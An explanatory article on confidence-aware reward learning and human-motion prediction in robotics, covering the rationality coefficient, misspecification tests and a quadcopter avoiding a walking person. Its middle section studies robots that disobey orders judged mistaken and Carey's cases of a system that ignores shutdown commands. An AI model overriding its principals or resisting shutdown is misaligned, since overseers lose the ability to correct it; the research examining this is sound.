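# Detecting when a robot's model of a person is wrong: confidence-aware reward learning and prediction

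## What a robot infers from human behaviour, and what the rationality coefficient measures

Many robots choose how to act using a reward function, a rule that gives better behaviour a higher score. An engineer can write this rule by hand, but hand-written rules leave things out, and two people may want different things from the same robot. Reward learning, a part of robotics and machine learning, tries to work out what a person wants by observing what they do and looking for the reward function that would explain it.

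Inverse reinforcement learning, the oldest form of reward learning, works from demonstrations of a task. Later work draws on many other kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat comparisons between two motions, pushes on a moving robot, instructions in ordinary language and even switching a robot off as choices that carry information about the person's reward function.

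Nearly all such methods assume that the robot can represent the person's real goal. If it can't, the calculation still returns an answer, and nothing in the answer shows that it is wrong. Confidence-aware methods, many of them from the University of California, Berkeley, also use the same behaviour to estimate how well any goal the robot can represent explains what the person just did.

### Features, weights and the hypothesis space

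In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm moves cups from a shelf to a kitchen table with an open laptop on it. The owner guides the arm through the movement by hand once or twice, and the robot has to infer from this how she likes cups carried. It scores a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of positions from start to finish, by its *features*, which are measurable aspects of behaviour that a reward can depend on. The three features are the arm's squared speed and the cup's distance from the table, each summed along the trajectory, and a penalty that applies only when the cup is within a fixed radius of the laptop.

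Each feature has a weight, a number for how much that feature matters to the person. The weights together form a list, or vector, with the symbol θ. The cost of a trajectory ξ is then a weighted sum:

cost(ξ) = θ₁ × speed total + θ₂ × table-distance total + θ₃ × laptop penalty

Cost is reward with the sign reversed, and papers in this field use either one. An owner with θ = (0, 1, 0) cares only about keeping the cup low over the table. With θ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), she cares about both the table and the laptop, but somewhat more about the laptop.

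The robot's *hypothesis space* is the set of goals it can consider, here all the permitted settings of those three weights. Suppose the owner mainly wants hot coffee kept away from her own body. No setting of the weights expresses that, because none of them applies to distance from the person. This is *misspecification*, meaning that the model cannot represent the true goal. More demonstrations do not fix it, because the robot can only use them to choose among goals that all omit what she cares about.

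A longer list of features makes the problem rarer but doesn't eliminate it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) note that features may come from an engineer, from data, or from a large language model that reads a description of the task. Each of these methods still produces a finite list. Bobu and colleagues make the same point about models without hand-written features, since any model, including a neural network, may fail to capture the motive behind some human action. They also don't think a robot can simply enlarge its model whenever new data arrive, because it would risk overfitting to the most recent data.

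### The Boltzmann choice model

The robot sees movements and has to infer weights. For that it needs an *observation model*, an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. The simplest assumption would be that people always do the best thing possible by their own lights. It is a poor one for somebody who is steering a seven-jointed arm through the air by hand. The usual replacement is the *Boltzmann choice model*, in which a person picks better options more often without always picking the best:

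P(option | θ, β) = exp(β × reward of that option under θ) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward under θ) over all the options

In this formula, the options for a comparison are the two motions shown, while the options for a demonstration are all the motions the person could have made, which nobody writes down. Jeon and colleagues call such a set implicit and warn that the robot's guess about it may be wrong, which would make its inference worse.

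The remaining symbol, β, is the *rationality coefficient*, which sets how closely a person's choices follow reward. With only two options, the probability of choosing each one depends only on β times the difference between their rewards. If one option's reward is one unit higher, a person with β = 0 chooses it half the time, a person with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 chooses it more than 99% of the time.

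At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so all options are equally likely whatever their reward. As β grows without limit, only the best options keep any appreciable probability. Jeon and colleagues point out that a choice then acts as a hard constraint that lets the robot discard every reward function under which some other option would have scored higher. This is efficient if the person never makes a mistake, but a single mistake makes the robot discard the true reward function.

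Psychologists and economists used this formula long before roboticists did. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for "good enough", meaning that their choices on average come within some margin ε of the best reward and are otherwise as random as that condition permits. A wider margin gives a smaller β.

β determines how much the robot learns from a single action, and so how quickly it becomes confident. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that the robot grows more confident, and possibly overconfident, as its assumed β rises. If β is 0 and the robot has no prior leaning, it learns nothing from what it sees. Assuming slightly too little rationality appears to be safer than assuming too much. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares four values of β, from random to optimal behaviour, in small simulated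 grid worlds and finds that with little data the method does best when it assumes the expert is less rational than they really are.

### From a trait of the person to a measure of the model

For a long time, the designer chose the value of β. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which brought Bayesian inference to this problem, describes its version of the coefficient as the degree of confidence one has in the expert's ability to choose good actions. The paper notes in a footnote that the coefficient is really another unknown on which the evidence depends, but treats it as a fixed parameter because that is simpler.

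Fixing β in advance is still common. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual models in effect set β to 1. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to specify β, and leaves inferring it from demonstrations to future work. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) finds the same practice in training chatbots on human preferences, where a fixed β represents the general noisiness of the people who compare answers. The paper instead proposes a method that uses a language model to estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias shaped each judgement, and lowers β for the suspicious ones. A low β in this method still means that the human judgement is considered unreliable.

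In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) kept the formula and let the robot estimate β while it watched a person. They interpreted a low β as a sign that the robot's model explains the person's current behaviour badly, however rational the person actually is, so they renamed the coefficient "model confidence". Bobu and colleagues applied the idea to robots that learn a task from people, calling it "situational confidence".

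The kitchen example shows why the renaming is reasonable. The owner guides the cup in a wide, smooth arc around herself and sets it down, exactly as she intended. But the robot scores only speed, table and laptop, and by those measures the arc is needlessly long and high. Whichever weights the robot tries, many other trajectories score better, so the formula gives her a low β. The estimate is low because a feature is missing. If the robot's list had included distance to the person, the same arc would have looked close to optimal and β would have been high.

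So the coefficient reflects any mismatch between model and behaviour, whichever of the two causes it. If an owner's hand slips, for example, no weights will explain the trajectory well. Bobu and colleagues concede that this is the weak point of the whole approach, since a person may want something outside the robot's hypothesis space and the robot may still explain the input tolerably well, mistaking misspecification for slight noise. They claim only that people should tend to look fairly close to optimal for some θ if the space contains the right goal, and far from optimal for every θ if it does not.

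A robot beside a person may not have long to detect that its model of them is wrong. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) examines how long a predictor takes to lower its estimate of β enough to indicate that the modelled reward is not what drives the person.

### Inferring the weights and β together

Once β is an unknown, the robot has two things to infer from one stream of behaviour. It keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), a table with a probability for every combination of weights and β it considers. When the person does something, the robot updates the table by Bayes' rule:

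new b(θ, β) = P(behaviour | θ, β) × old b(θ, β) ÷ the sum of that same product over all combinations

The robot raises or lowers the probability of each combination of θ and β according to how probable that combination made the behaviour. Summing the table over β gives the belief about what the person wants, and summing it over θ gives the belief about β, which is the *confidence estimate*. The robot can also find the β that best fits the behaviour for each θ separately. This check is more useful, because misspecification ought to show as a low β for every θ.

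Doing this exactly is impossible for a real arm, because the denominator of the choice model runs over every motion the arm could have made, and θ and β are continuous. Bobu and colleagues instead use a finite grid of values for both and a sample of alternative trajectories. When a person pushes on a moving arm, the estimate is needed almost immediately, so they use a separate, faster approximation for β. Where the full table over θ and β is impractical, Fisac and colleagues suggest keeping a single running estimate of θ and applying Bayes' rule only to β.

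β is also meaningful only if the scale of the weights θ is fixed, because β and θ appear in the choice model only as a product. Multiplying all the weights by a number c and dividing β by c leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, the weights (3, 4) with β = 1 predict the same behaviour as the weights (0.6, 0.8) with β = 5, so no amount of data could distinguish them. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies the same ambiguity in competitive two-player games, where a highly rational player behaves just the same when the stakes are low as a very erratic one does when they are high.

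Bobu and colleagues solve this by allowing only vectors θ of length 1, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Of the two settings above, this excludes (3, 4), which has length 5, and keeps (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, with β = 5. The direction of θ now gives the relative importance of the features and β gives the overall scale, so the robot can compare the β values it finds for different hypotheses.

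Virk and colleagues prove for their games that fixing the length of the weight vector is enough to recover both the weights and β, provided that the features differ sufficiently between the available actions and that the players are not choosing uniformly at random (β = 0), since random choices don't depend on the weights. They also show that if the assumed length is wrong, the relative importance of the features is still recovered correctly, but the estimate of β is off by a constant factor. Similarly, a designer who measures distance in centimetres gets a different β from the same behaviour than one who uses metres. A β of 5 is therefore not high or low in itself, and a threshold that works for one robot and task may not suit another.

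### Three paths

A small calculation shows the update at work. It is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. The owner can carry the cup along path A, B or C. Hypothesis 1 is that she cares about the laptop, and it assigns the three paths costs of 0, 1 and 1. Hypothesis 2 is that she cares about the table, with costs of 1, 0 and 1. Path C, the one that keeps the cup away from her body, is a bad path under both. The robot considers three values of β, namely 0.1, 1 and 10, and starts with equal probability on all six combinations. The choice model then gives these probabilities:

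| β | Path A under hypothesis 1 | Path A under hypothesis 2 | Path C under either hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Suppose she takes path A. Because the starting probabilities were equal, the robot only has to add up the columns. Hypothesis 1 totals 0.356 + 0.576 + 1.000 = 1.932 and hypothesis 2 totals 0.534, so the probability of hypothesis 1 is now 1.932/2.466, or about 78%. The most likely value of β is now 10, at 41%, followed by 1 at 32% and 0.1 at 27%. The robot's belief has shifted toward higher β because one hypothesis explains her choice perfectly, but it has not shifted far, since even a nearly random person takes path A about a third of the time.

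If she takes path C instead, both hypotheses get the same total, 0.534, so each stays at 50%. But the robot's belief about β shifts to about 60% on β = 0.1 and 40% on β = 1, with less than 0.01% on β = 10. A robot with a fixed β would also stay at 50/50, but its belief would contain no sign that anything unusual had happened.

That single choice practically excludes β = 10, by a factor of about 7,000, but favours 0.1 over 1 only by a factor of 1.5. It does not show whether she took path C on purpose, to avoid her own body, or by accident. Further choices of C would lower the estimate of β even more, but a low β alone would not show why she made them.

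### When every hypothesis is wrong

Many methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's, keep a probability distribution over θ instead of committing to a single goal, and plan with all of it. Bobu and colleagues argue that this is not enough to protect the robot, because the distribution represents uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct but not about whether any of them is. The probabilities must add up to one, and Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, so a hypothesis that explains the behaviour badly still gains probability if its rivals explain it worse.

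Suppose path C costs 0.8 under hypothesis 2 instead of 1, perhaps because it dips slightly towards the table at the end, and a designer who expects competent users has fixed β at 10. When the owner takes path C, the robot's probability for hypothesis 2, that she cares about the table, rises from 50% to 88%. Yet under that hypothesis she had only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of taking path C. Each further trip along path C would make the robot surer that she cares about the table. Bobu and colleagues call this *unintended learning*, a change in the robot's weights that the person never meant to cause.

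When β could be 0.1, 1 or 10, the same choice moves the probability of hypothesis 2 only to 52%. Nearly all the weight is now on the low values of β, where the difference between a cost of 0.8 and a cost of 1 hardly matters. The update itself limits the shift, without any separate rule. In the limiting case that Bobu and colleagues describe, all the weight is on β = 0 for every θ. The behaviour is then equally probable under all hypotheses, so the belief about θ stays at its prior and the robot in effect ignores the input.

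When ignoring the input is not enough, the robot needs an explicit test. In Bobu and colleagues' test, the robot raises a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ in the hypothesis space. The condition must hold for every θ because, even when the hypothesis space is adequate, most hypotheses explain the person badly, and only one needs to explain them well. The right response depends on the setting. A robot with low confidence can widen its predictions of what the person will do next, give the input less weight or none, hand control back to the person, or stop and ask.

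## Orders from an imperfect person: when a robot should doubt its own features

Three years before Bobu and colleagues published their test, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), also at Berkeley, tried a simpler check on the same problem. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, they studied a robot that takes orders but sometimes has good reason to disobey. In their example, a self-driving car should give up control when its owner takes over because it is driving too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident. To tell these cases apart, the car needs a model of what people want, and the later part of the study examines what happens when that model is wrong.

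### Obedience and the advantage of disobeying

In each round the person orders an action, and the robot then chooses its own action, which may differ from the one she ordered. Both work for the same reward, a weighted sum of features as in the kitchen example, but only the person knows the weights θ. The robot learns about the weights only from her orders. She follows the Boltzmann choice model, so some of her orders are mistakes. Milli and colleagues also make each round independent of the last, so the robot never has to plan ahead.

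*Obedience* here means the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward the robot earns on average by acting on its own estimate instead of following the order. A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, because it follows every order, including the mistaken ones.

Suppose each round offers two options whose rewards differ by one unit, and the person's β is 1, so she names the better option 73% of the time. An obedient robot takes the worse option in the other 27% of rounds. A robot that has worked out her weights always takes the better one, so it gains 0.27 more reward per round on average but follows only 73% of her orders. If her β were 0.1, she would be right only slightly more than half the time and the advantage would rise to 0.475, but the robot would need many more orders to learn her weights. In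 simulations, Milli and colleagues find that when the person is less rational, the robot eventually gains a larger advantage over an obedient one but learns more slowly.

Reward is a weighted sum of features, so an action's expected reward is its features multiplied by the average θ in the robot's belief. The robot takes the action with the highest expected reward. The ordered action is always one of its options, so on average the robot does at least as well as it would by obeying. Milli and colleagues prove that this ideal robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If she is not, it ends up obeying her exactly when her order is the best action. These results assume that the robot's belief is based on the right features and the right β.

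### Which orders a robot can explain

Keeping a full belief over θ is expensive, so a robot may settle for a single estimate. Milli and colleagues concentrate on the *maximum likelihood* estimate, the weights that make the orders so far most probable, with no prior leaning towards any of them. It behaves in a particular way after the very first order. With only one order to account for, the robot looks for weights under which that order was the best choice, and if any exist it adopts such weights and obeys. (Longer weight vectors make the order ever more probable, so the designer has to cap their length.)

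Milli and colleagues call an order *undominated* if some weights on the robot's features would make it best; otherwise it is dominated. The robot refuses a first order only if that order is dominated. Suppose the robot can carry a cup at a low, middle or high level, and height is its only feature. The low path is best if the owner likes cups low, and the high path is best if she likes them high. No weight on height makes the middle path better than both of the others, so an order to use it is dominated. She may have misspoken, or she may have a reason the robot cannot represent, such as a lamp hanging over the table and a laptop standing on it.

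Robots that start with a prior can refuse an undominated first order, because the prior may outweigh a single piece of evidence. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot of this type follows the first order, the maximum likelihood robot does too.

### A wrong β

The 2017 paper divides reward by β, so a β of 0 means perfect rationality. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a doctoral thesis that retells the study, multiplies reward by β, as this section does.

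A wrong β does not change what the maximum likelihood robot does. If it assumes half the true β, it infers weights twice as large, which rank the actions in the same order. Milli and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method equivalent to the same estimate with β set to 1, works well in practice.

The ideal Bayesian robot does not have this protection, since its prior already favours weights of a certain length. According to Hadfield-Menell, it obeys too much if it assumes the person is more rational than she is, and overrides her too often if it assumes she is less rational. The second error is more worrying when somebody is trying to stop a machine. So the earlier finding that underestimating rationality is the safer mistake applies to how well a robot learns a reward, not to whether it should follow an order.

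Later theory supports the first half of this result in more general settings. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that under the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward still ranks behaviours correctly when β is wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) agrees about β but finds that some models are not robust to any error in the discount parameter, which sets how much less later rewards count. That parameter has no effect in Milli and colleagues' setting, because its rounds are independent. These results also do not cover people whose errors are systematic rather than random, and Milli and colleagues say that people are not truly noisily rational.

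### Missing and superfluous features

Wrong features do far more damage. In the simulations the person cares about ten features and chooses among ten actions, and a computer draws both her weights and the actions' features at random. Her β is 2 in the paper's notation, or 0.5 in the one used here. As her weight vector is typically about three units long, that corresponds to a β of roughly 1.5 on Bobu and colleagues' scale, where weights have length 1. She is fairly noisy, in other words. Milli and colleagues then gave the maximum likelihood robot anything from one feature to twenty, where the first ten are the ones she cares about and the rest are irrelevant. Hadfield-Menell describes the outcome at three points in time:

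| Step | Robot with missing features | Robot with ten irrelevant features added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disobeys too much and loses reward | No effect |
| 10 | Still disobeys too much and loses reward | Obeys too much and leaves mistakes uncorrected that it could have detected |
| 100 | Never recovers, and goes on "correcting" orders that were right | The loss has gone |

Irrelevant features only slow the robot's learning, since with enough orders it learns to give them no weight. A robot that lacks relevant features can end up with a negative autonomy advantage, meaning the person would have been better off with one that simply obeyed her. Milli and colleagues conclude that a designer in doubt should give the robot too many features rather than too few.

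### Ten orders and a decision

Their test for missing features relies on the fact that a maximum likelihood robot obeys a first order whenever its features can explain that order. During an initial *burn-in* period, the robot does exactly what the person says. It also treats each order as if it were the first, estimates the weights from that order alone, and checks whether the ordered action is best under those weights. At the end of the period, it calculates the share of orders that passed.

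If the share is below 1 − ε, for a small ε the designer chooses, the robot concludes that it probably has the wrong features and obeys every order from then on. Otherwise, it starts to act on its estimate from all the orders so far. Milli and colleagues used a burn-in of ten orders. They don't state their ε, but with ten orders the share can only change in steps of 0.1, so for any ε below 0.1 a single inexplicable order makes the robot obey every later order.

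In the simulations, this robot earned a higher advantage than the plain maximum likelihood robot when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues plot the gain but give no number for it in the text. The simulated person followed the Boltzmann model exactly, so the result is little evidence of how often real owners would trigger the test.

This test resembles Bobu and colleagues' later one, in which the robot doubts its model only if every θ explains the person badly. But this test gives only a yes or no for each order, and how much it can detect depends on the number of options and features. A robot that knows one of the ten features can rate only two of its ten actions as best, the one with the most of that feature and the one with the least. Most orders are then dominated, and ten orders will almost certainly set off the test.

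A robot that knows nine of the ten features can explain any order. Its ten possible actions are random points in nine dimensions, so each is a corner of the shape they span. Every corner lies farthest out in some direction, so some weights always make the ordered action best, provided the cap on their length is loose enough to allow them. The robot will therefore never discover the tenth feature. This probably does little harm in the simulation, where no feature matters more than another on average. In a kitchen, the missing feature could matter much more if, for example, it were the distance between hot coffee and the owner's lap.

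The same geometry determines whether the test confuses noise with a missing feature. With nine or more features and ten actions, a person who chose orders at random would pass, and should, because carelessness is no evidence about the feature list. With two features and ten actions, several actions are usually dominated, and a careless person will occasionally order one of them even if the robot has exactly the right two features. Milli and colleagues note that the share of explained orders should be near one only if dominated orders are rare. (The printed sentence has "undominated", which must be a slip.) The test therefore rarely mistakes noise for a missing feature when the robot could explain nearly any order, but the robot is then also least likely to notice a feature that really is missing.

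Another limit is that the robot makes its decision only once. If something starts to matter to the owner after the tenth order, say because a toddler has begun to walk, a robot that passed the test will not repeat it. A robot that failed because the owner misspoke once will follow orders literally from then on.

### Carey's reply

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the proof in favour of disobedience holds only if the robot's belief about the person is correct, and that an off switch is there for the cases when it is wrong. In Carey's example, an AI system chooses between a safe path worth 1 to the person and a risky path worth 2 if her θ is 0 and −50 if it is 1, with both values of θ equally likely. One time in ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the system scores the second outcome as +54. The faulty system then prefers the risky path whatever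 it learns about θ. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting average loss of 2.5 is more than the person can gain from the rest of the game.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the system only treats the command as evidence about θ, because no value of θ makes it rate the risky path as bad. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the person can order the safe path, shut the system down if it takes the risky one, and get an expected value of 0.9.

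Carey also describes a case in which a robot passes the burn-in test despite having a wrong model. A person repeatedly orders the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats the two as a single action, which the robot always carries out by doing the worse one. The robot can explain every order, so it passes the test and then does the wrong thing indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore orders to shut down. Carey's version of the test requires the model to predict the person's orders accurately, which is stricter than what Milli and colleagues propose, so the example works against their version as well. It shows that the test, which is meant to detect a feature missing from the reward, can miss errors elsewhere in the model.

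*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that a robot treats a shutdown as evidence about what the person wants. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system is faulty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, giving safety its own reward functions that take priority over the task reward. The two positions are compatible for a kitchen robot, which could use its own judgement about where to carry a cup and still stop unconditionally when told to.

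### What an order adds to watching

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell points out that people who know a robot is watching behave differently, often to be more informative. He adds that describing one's goals in words only makes sense if one expects the words to change what the machine does later. An order can therefore carry information that the same person's unobserved behaviour would not.

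Milli and colleagues' robot does not use this extra information. It treats each order as a noisy attempt to name the best action for that round, and they acknowledge that the usual assumption of an unaware person is a limitation. Using the information can also be risky. In a related setting, Hadfield-Menell finds that people who use their orders purely as signals can teach a robot as fast as possible, but that the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot interprets the signals by a different code. For example, if an owner makes a point by ordering the cup carried absurdly far from the laptop, the robot might take her literally.

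Even a plain order has an advantage over observation, because it names one of the robot's own options in its own situation. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot that watches someone's morning routine, naively adopts the reward it infers, and then washes its own face and tries to drink the coffee. A robot given an order can compare it with what it would have done and examine any disagreement before moving. If it doubts its model, it can also obey the order. A robot trying to get past a stranger on foot has no order to follow, so it must decide for itself how to act when it doubts its model.

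## A quadcopter flying around a walking person

Fisac and colleagues studied this problem with a small quadcopter that has to cross a room while a person walks through it. The room is 3.66 metres square and 2 metres high. The drone must stay out of a square column, 0.3 metres wide and centred on the person, that extends from floor to ceiling, so it cannot fly over her. Fisac and colleagues assume that she expects the drone to avoid her, which makes the drone solely responsible for keeping clear. Its planner limits it to 0.25 metres per second along each axis, while she walks at about 1 metre per second, so it cannot rely on speed and has to predict where she will be.

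### How the drone models walking

In the model, the person is a point on the floor that at any moment either stands still or moves at walking pace in some direction. Her reward is the negative of the distance she walks, and her path must end at a goal, so her best path is a straight line to it. The symbol θ now stands for the goal. Since the reward is a distance in metres, there are no weights to trade off against β.

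The kitchen robot applied the Boltzmann choice model to whole trajectories. The drone sees a walk one step at a time and has to score each step before the walk is over, so it uses the *Q-value*, which is the reward for a step plus the best reward she can still get afterwards. For a goal g, this is:

Q(step) = −(length of the step) − (distance from her new position to g)

Suppose, for illustration, that her goal is 3 metres to the east, that she moves one metre at a time, and that she can stand still or go in any of eight compass directions. The choice model then gives these probabilities for her next step:

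| Next step | Q | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | −3.00 | 11.7% | 22.5% | 49.1% |
| East, straight towards the goal | −3.00 | 11.7% | 22.5% | 49.1% |
| North-east (south-east is the same) | −3.40 | 11.4% | 15.1% | 0.9% |
| North (south is the same) | −4.16 | 11.0% | 7.0% | 0.0004% |
| North-west (south-west is the same) | −4.77 | 10.7% | 3.8% | under 0.0001% |
| West, straight back | −5.00 | 10.5% | 3.0% | under 0.0001% |

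At β = 0.05, the model predicts that she is almost as likely to turn round as to go straight on. At β = 10, it predicts that she will almost always walk towards the goal or stop. Standing still scores as well as walking straight ahead, because she travels no distance and gets no further from the goal. So if she stops halfway to read a message, this is perfectly rational under the formula, and the drone's confidence in its model goes up.

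### A confidence estimate that can recover

The drone calculates her velocity from the change in her position and uses it to update its belief over β by Bayes' rule. Fisac and colleagues use about ten values of β, each the same multiple of the one before. The update has to be extremely fast, which rules out a continuous range or a long list, and they found that ten values were enough for a significant improvement over a fixed β.

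Now suppose she steps north to avoid a coffee spill that the drone does not know about. If the drone started with equal probability on the three values of β in the table, it now puts 61% on 0.05, 39% on 1 and 0.002% on 10.

The drone predicts her next step by averaging the columns of the table, weighted by this belief. It repeats the calculation from every position she might have reached to get a probability for each patch of floor at each future moment. While nearly all the belief is on β = 10, the predictions form a narrow strip between her and the goal. When the belief moves to low values of β, they spread into a broad area around her that includes the way round the spill.

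On her website, Sylvia Herbert, one of Fisac's co-authors, gives the example of a bee that flies into the room. The drone has no model of bees, but its predictions still widen if the person starts to swerve. A low β cannot distinguish noise from something missing in the model, but this does little harm here. A person dodging a bee and a person unsteady on her feet are both hard to predict, and it makes sense to leave more room for either. However, the drone learns nothing about the cause, so it will be just as unprepared when the next person swerves for the same reason.

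The same model may describe a person well at one moment and badly at the next, so Fisac and colleagues treat β as a hidden state that changes over time. Between observations, they shift the belief slightly towards equal probability on all values of β, so older evidence counts for less. Without this smoothing, the drone would take a long time to regain confidence after a single swerve. In the example, the probability of β = 10 has dropped to 0.002%. If every later step straight towards the goal had the probabilities in the table, the person would have to take 13 such steps before β = 10 became the most probable value again, and she would reach the goal long before that. If the drone instead mixes in 10% of a uniform belief after each step (an illustrative figure), three steps are enough. The drawback of faster forgetting is that the drone will sooner trust a person who has just been hard to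 predict.

Recovery time also depends on how the person moves. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where a predictor initially assigns 90% probability to a person moving at random, but she is actually walking straight ahead with small deviations. The predictor takes at least 3.2 seconds to assign 90% probability to the correct model, and 11.2 seconds if she keeps drifting about 15 degrees off the line. A person can walk across a room the size of Fisac and colleagues' in under four seconds.

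### When she is heading for none of the listed goals

Usually the drone does not know where she is going. It then keeps a joint belief over β and her destination, as the kitchen robot does over β and the feature weights θ. The drone has a list of places people often walk to, and it assigns a probability to each pairing of a place with a value of β. Fisac and colleagues leave her walking speed out of this belief. The drone keeps a running average of her recent speed and uses it both to update the belief and to make predictions.

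When she walks to a listed place, the robot's belief settles on that place with a high β. When she goes somewhere else, her steps don't fit any of the listed places well, so the belief shifts to low values of β for all of them. Fisac and colleagues suggest that the robot could also use such a drop to decide when to re-estimate the rest of its model.

A predictor that tracks goals without β cannot represent this doubt. Bansal and colleagues simulate a person who walks to an unmodelled goal midway between two modelled ones. The predictor can only divide its probability between the two wrong goals, so it assigns too little to the space straight ahead of her, and the robot collides with her. An estimate of β would probably have fallen in this case, because each of her steps is somewhat off the direct line to either goal, but Bansal and colleagues chose a different remedy. Their predictor uses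 the model only to sort her possible actions into likely and unlikely ones. It then treats the likely actions as equally probable and computes every position she could reach through them. A step between the two goals counts as likely, so the robot stays out of her way. They obtained the same result with a wheeled robot and a real person.

### A safety bubble around the drone

The drone also doesn't fly exactly where its planner sends it. The planner treats the drone as a point that can change its velocity instantly, but a real quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate, and moving air pushes it off course. Many planners add a rule-of-thumb margin for this error. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) had introduced a way to calculate a margin with a guarantee.

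They do this calculation before the flight, as a game of pursuit. A realistic model of the drone chases the planner's moving point, while the point moves to get as far away as possible and the wind, up to a fixed strength, blows in the worst possible direction. The *tracking error bound* is the greatest distance that can ever open up between the drone and the point. The actual error is usually smaller, because a real planner doesn't move the point to evade the drone. The same calculation produces a table of the best control for every relative position, which the drone can look up in flight. Herbert and colleagues describe the bound as a "safety bubble" around the planned position. The drone can use any controller inside the bubble, but at the edge it must use the control from the table.

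The bubble can be large. For a simulated quadrotor following a planner that moved at up to 0.5 metres per second along each axis, in wind of up to 0.1 metres per second, Herbert and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.81 metres in each direction. In a room 3.66 metres wide, a bubble that size would leave little space to get past anyone. Fisac and colleagues do not state the bound for their drone, but its planner moves at half that speed, which should make the planner easier for the drone to follow.

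Herbert and colleagues used fixed obstacles. To extend the method to a person, Fisac and colleagues add the size of the bubble to the 0.3-metre square that the drone must avoid. This gives a rectangle on the floor around each planned position, and a collision is possible if the person is inside it. For each future moment, the planner adds up the predicted probability that she will be in the rectangle and rejects the position if the total exceeds 1%.

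The drone is allowed to take some risk, because the predictions give a small probability to almost every place she could get to, and a drone that accepted no risk might never find a route. The system's designer or operator chooses how much risk to accept. The table above shows how much β then affects where the drone may fly. A drone that assumes β = 10 may plan to be one metre north of her in a second's time, or even diagonally ahead of her, since both positions carry a risk of less than 1%. At β = 0.05, all nine positions carry a risk of over 10%, and the drone must avoid all of them.

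### The highest risk at any single moment

The 1% limit is meant to apply to the whole flight, that is, to the probability that she is in the rectangle at any moment along the path. To calculate this exactly, the drone would have to consider every path she might take, which is too slow. Fisac and colleagues replace it with the highest probability at any single moment:

P(collision at some moment) ≈ the largest, over all moments, of P(collision at that moment)

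The probability of a collision somewhere on the path is at least as high as the risk at the riskiest moment, because a collision at that moment is also a collision on the path. It can be much higher. Suppose a plan has twenty moments with a risk of 0.9% each. The planner rates the plan at 0.9% and accepts it. If the moments were independent, the probability of a collision on the path would be about 17%. Fisac and colleagues reject independence as unrealistic and too cautious, since people move continuously and someone who is out of the way now will almost certainly still be out of the way a tenth of a second later. The true probability for this plan is therefore probably between 0.9% and 17%.

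The approximation also saves time. The planner searches a tree of future positions, and when one position fails the test, the planner can discard every path through that position.

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic. They argue that this is acceptable because the drone keeps replanning as new predictions arrive, so if the risk of a collision rises, it will change course in time.

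This is a reasonable defence as long as the drone still has a way out when the risk becomes visible, but the method does not guarantee that. The person walks a metre while the drone moves 25 centimetres along one axis. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) uses the same rule with several drones and reports that each one replans every 50 to 300 milliseconds. In 300 milliseconds a person walks 30 centimetres, the full width of the square around her that the drone has to avoid. The paper lists recursive feasibility, the property that a planner with a safe plan now will also find one at the next step, as future work. Fisac and colleagues describe their trajectories as collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability", which is more than the approximation supports. The later journal article *Confidence-aware motion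 prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) claims this only "to a good approximation".

### Forty-eight recorded walks

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with an infrared motion-capture system, 16 walks in each of three set-ups. They then replayed each walk while a simulated drone flew through the same space to its goal. One version of the drone inferred β. The other two used the same planner with β fixed at either 0.05, for constant low confidence in the model, or 10, for constant high confidence. For each flight, they measured how close the drone came to the person, as a proxy for safety, and how long it took to reach its goal.

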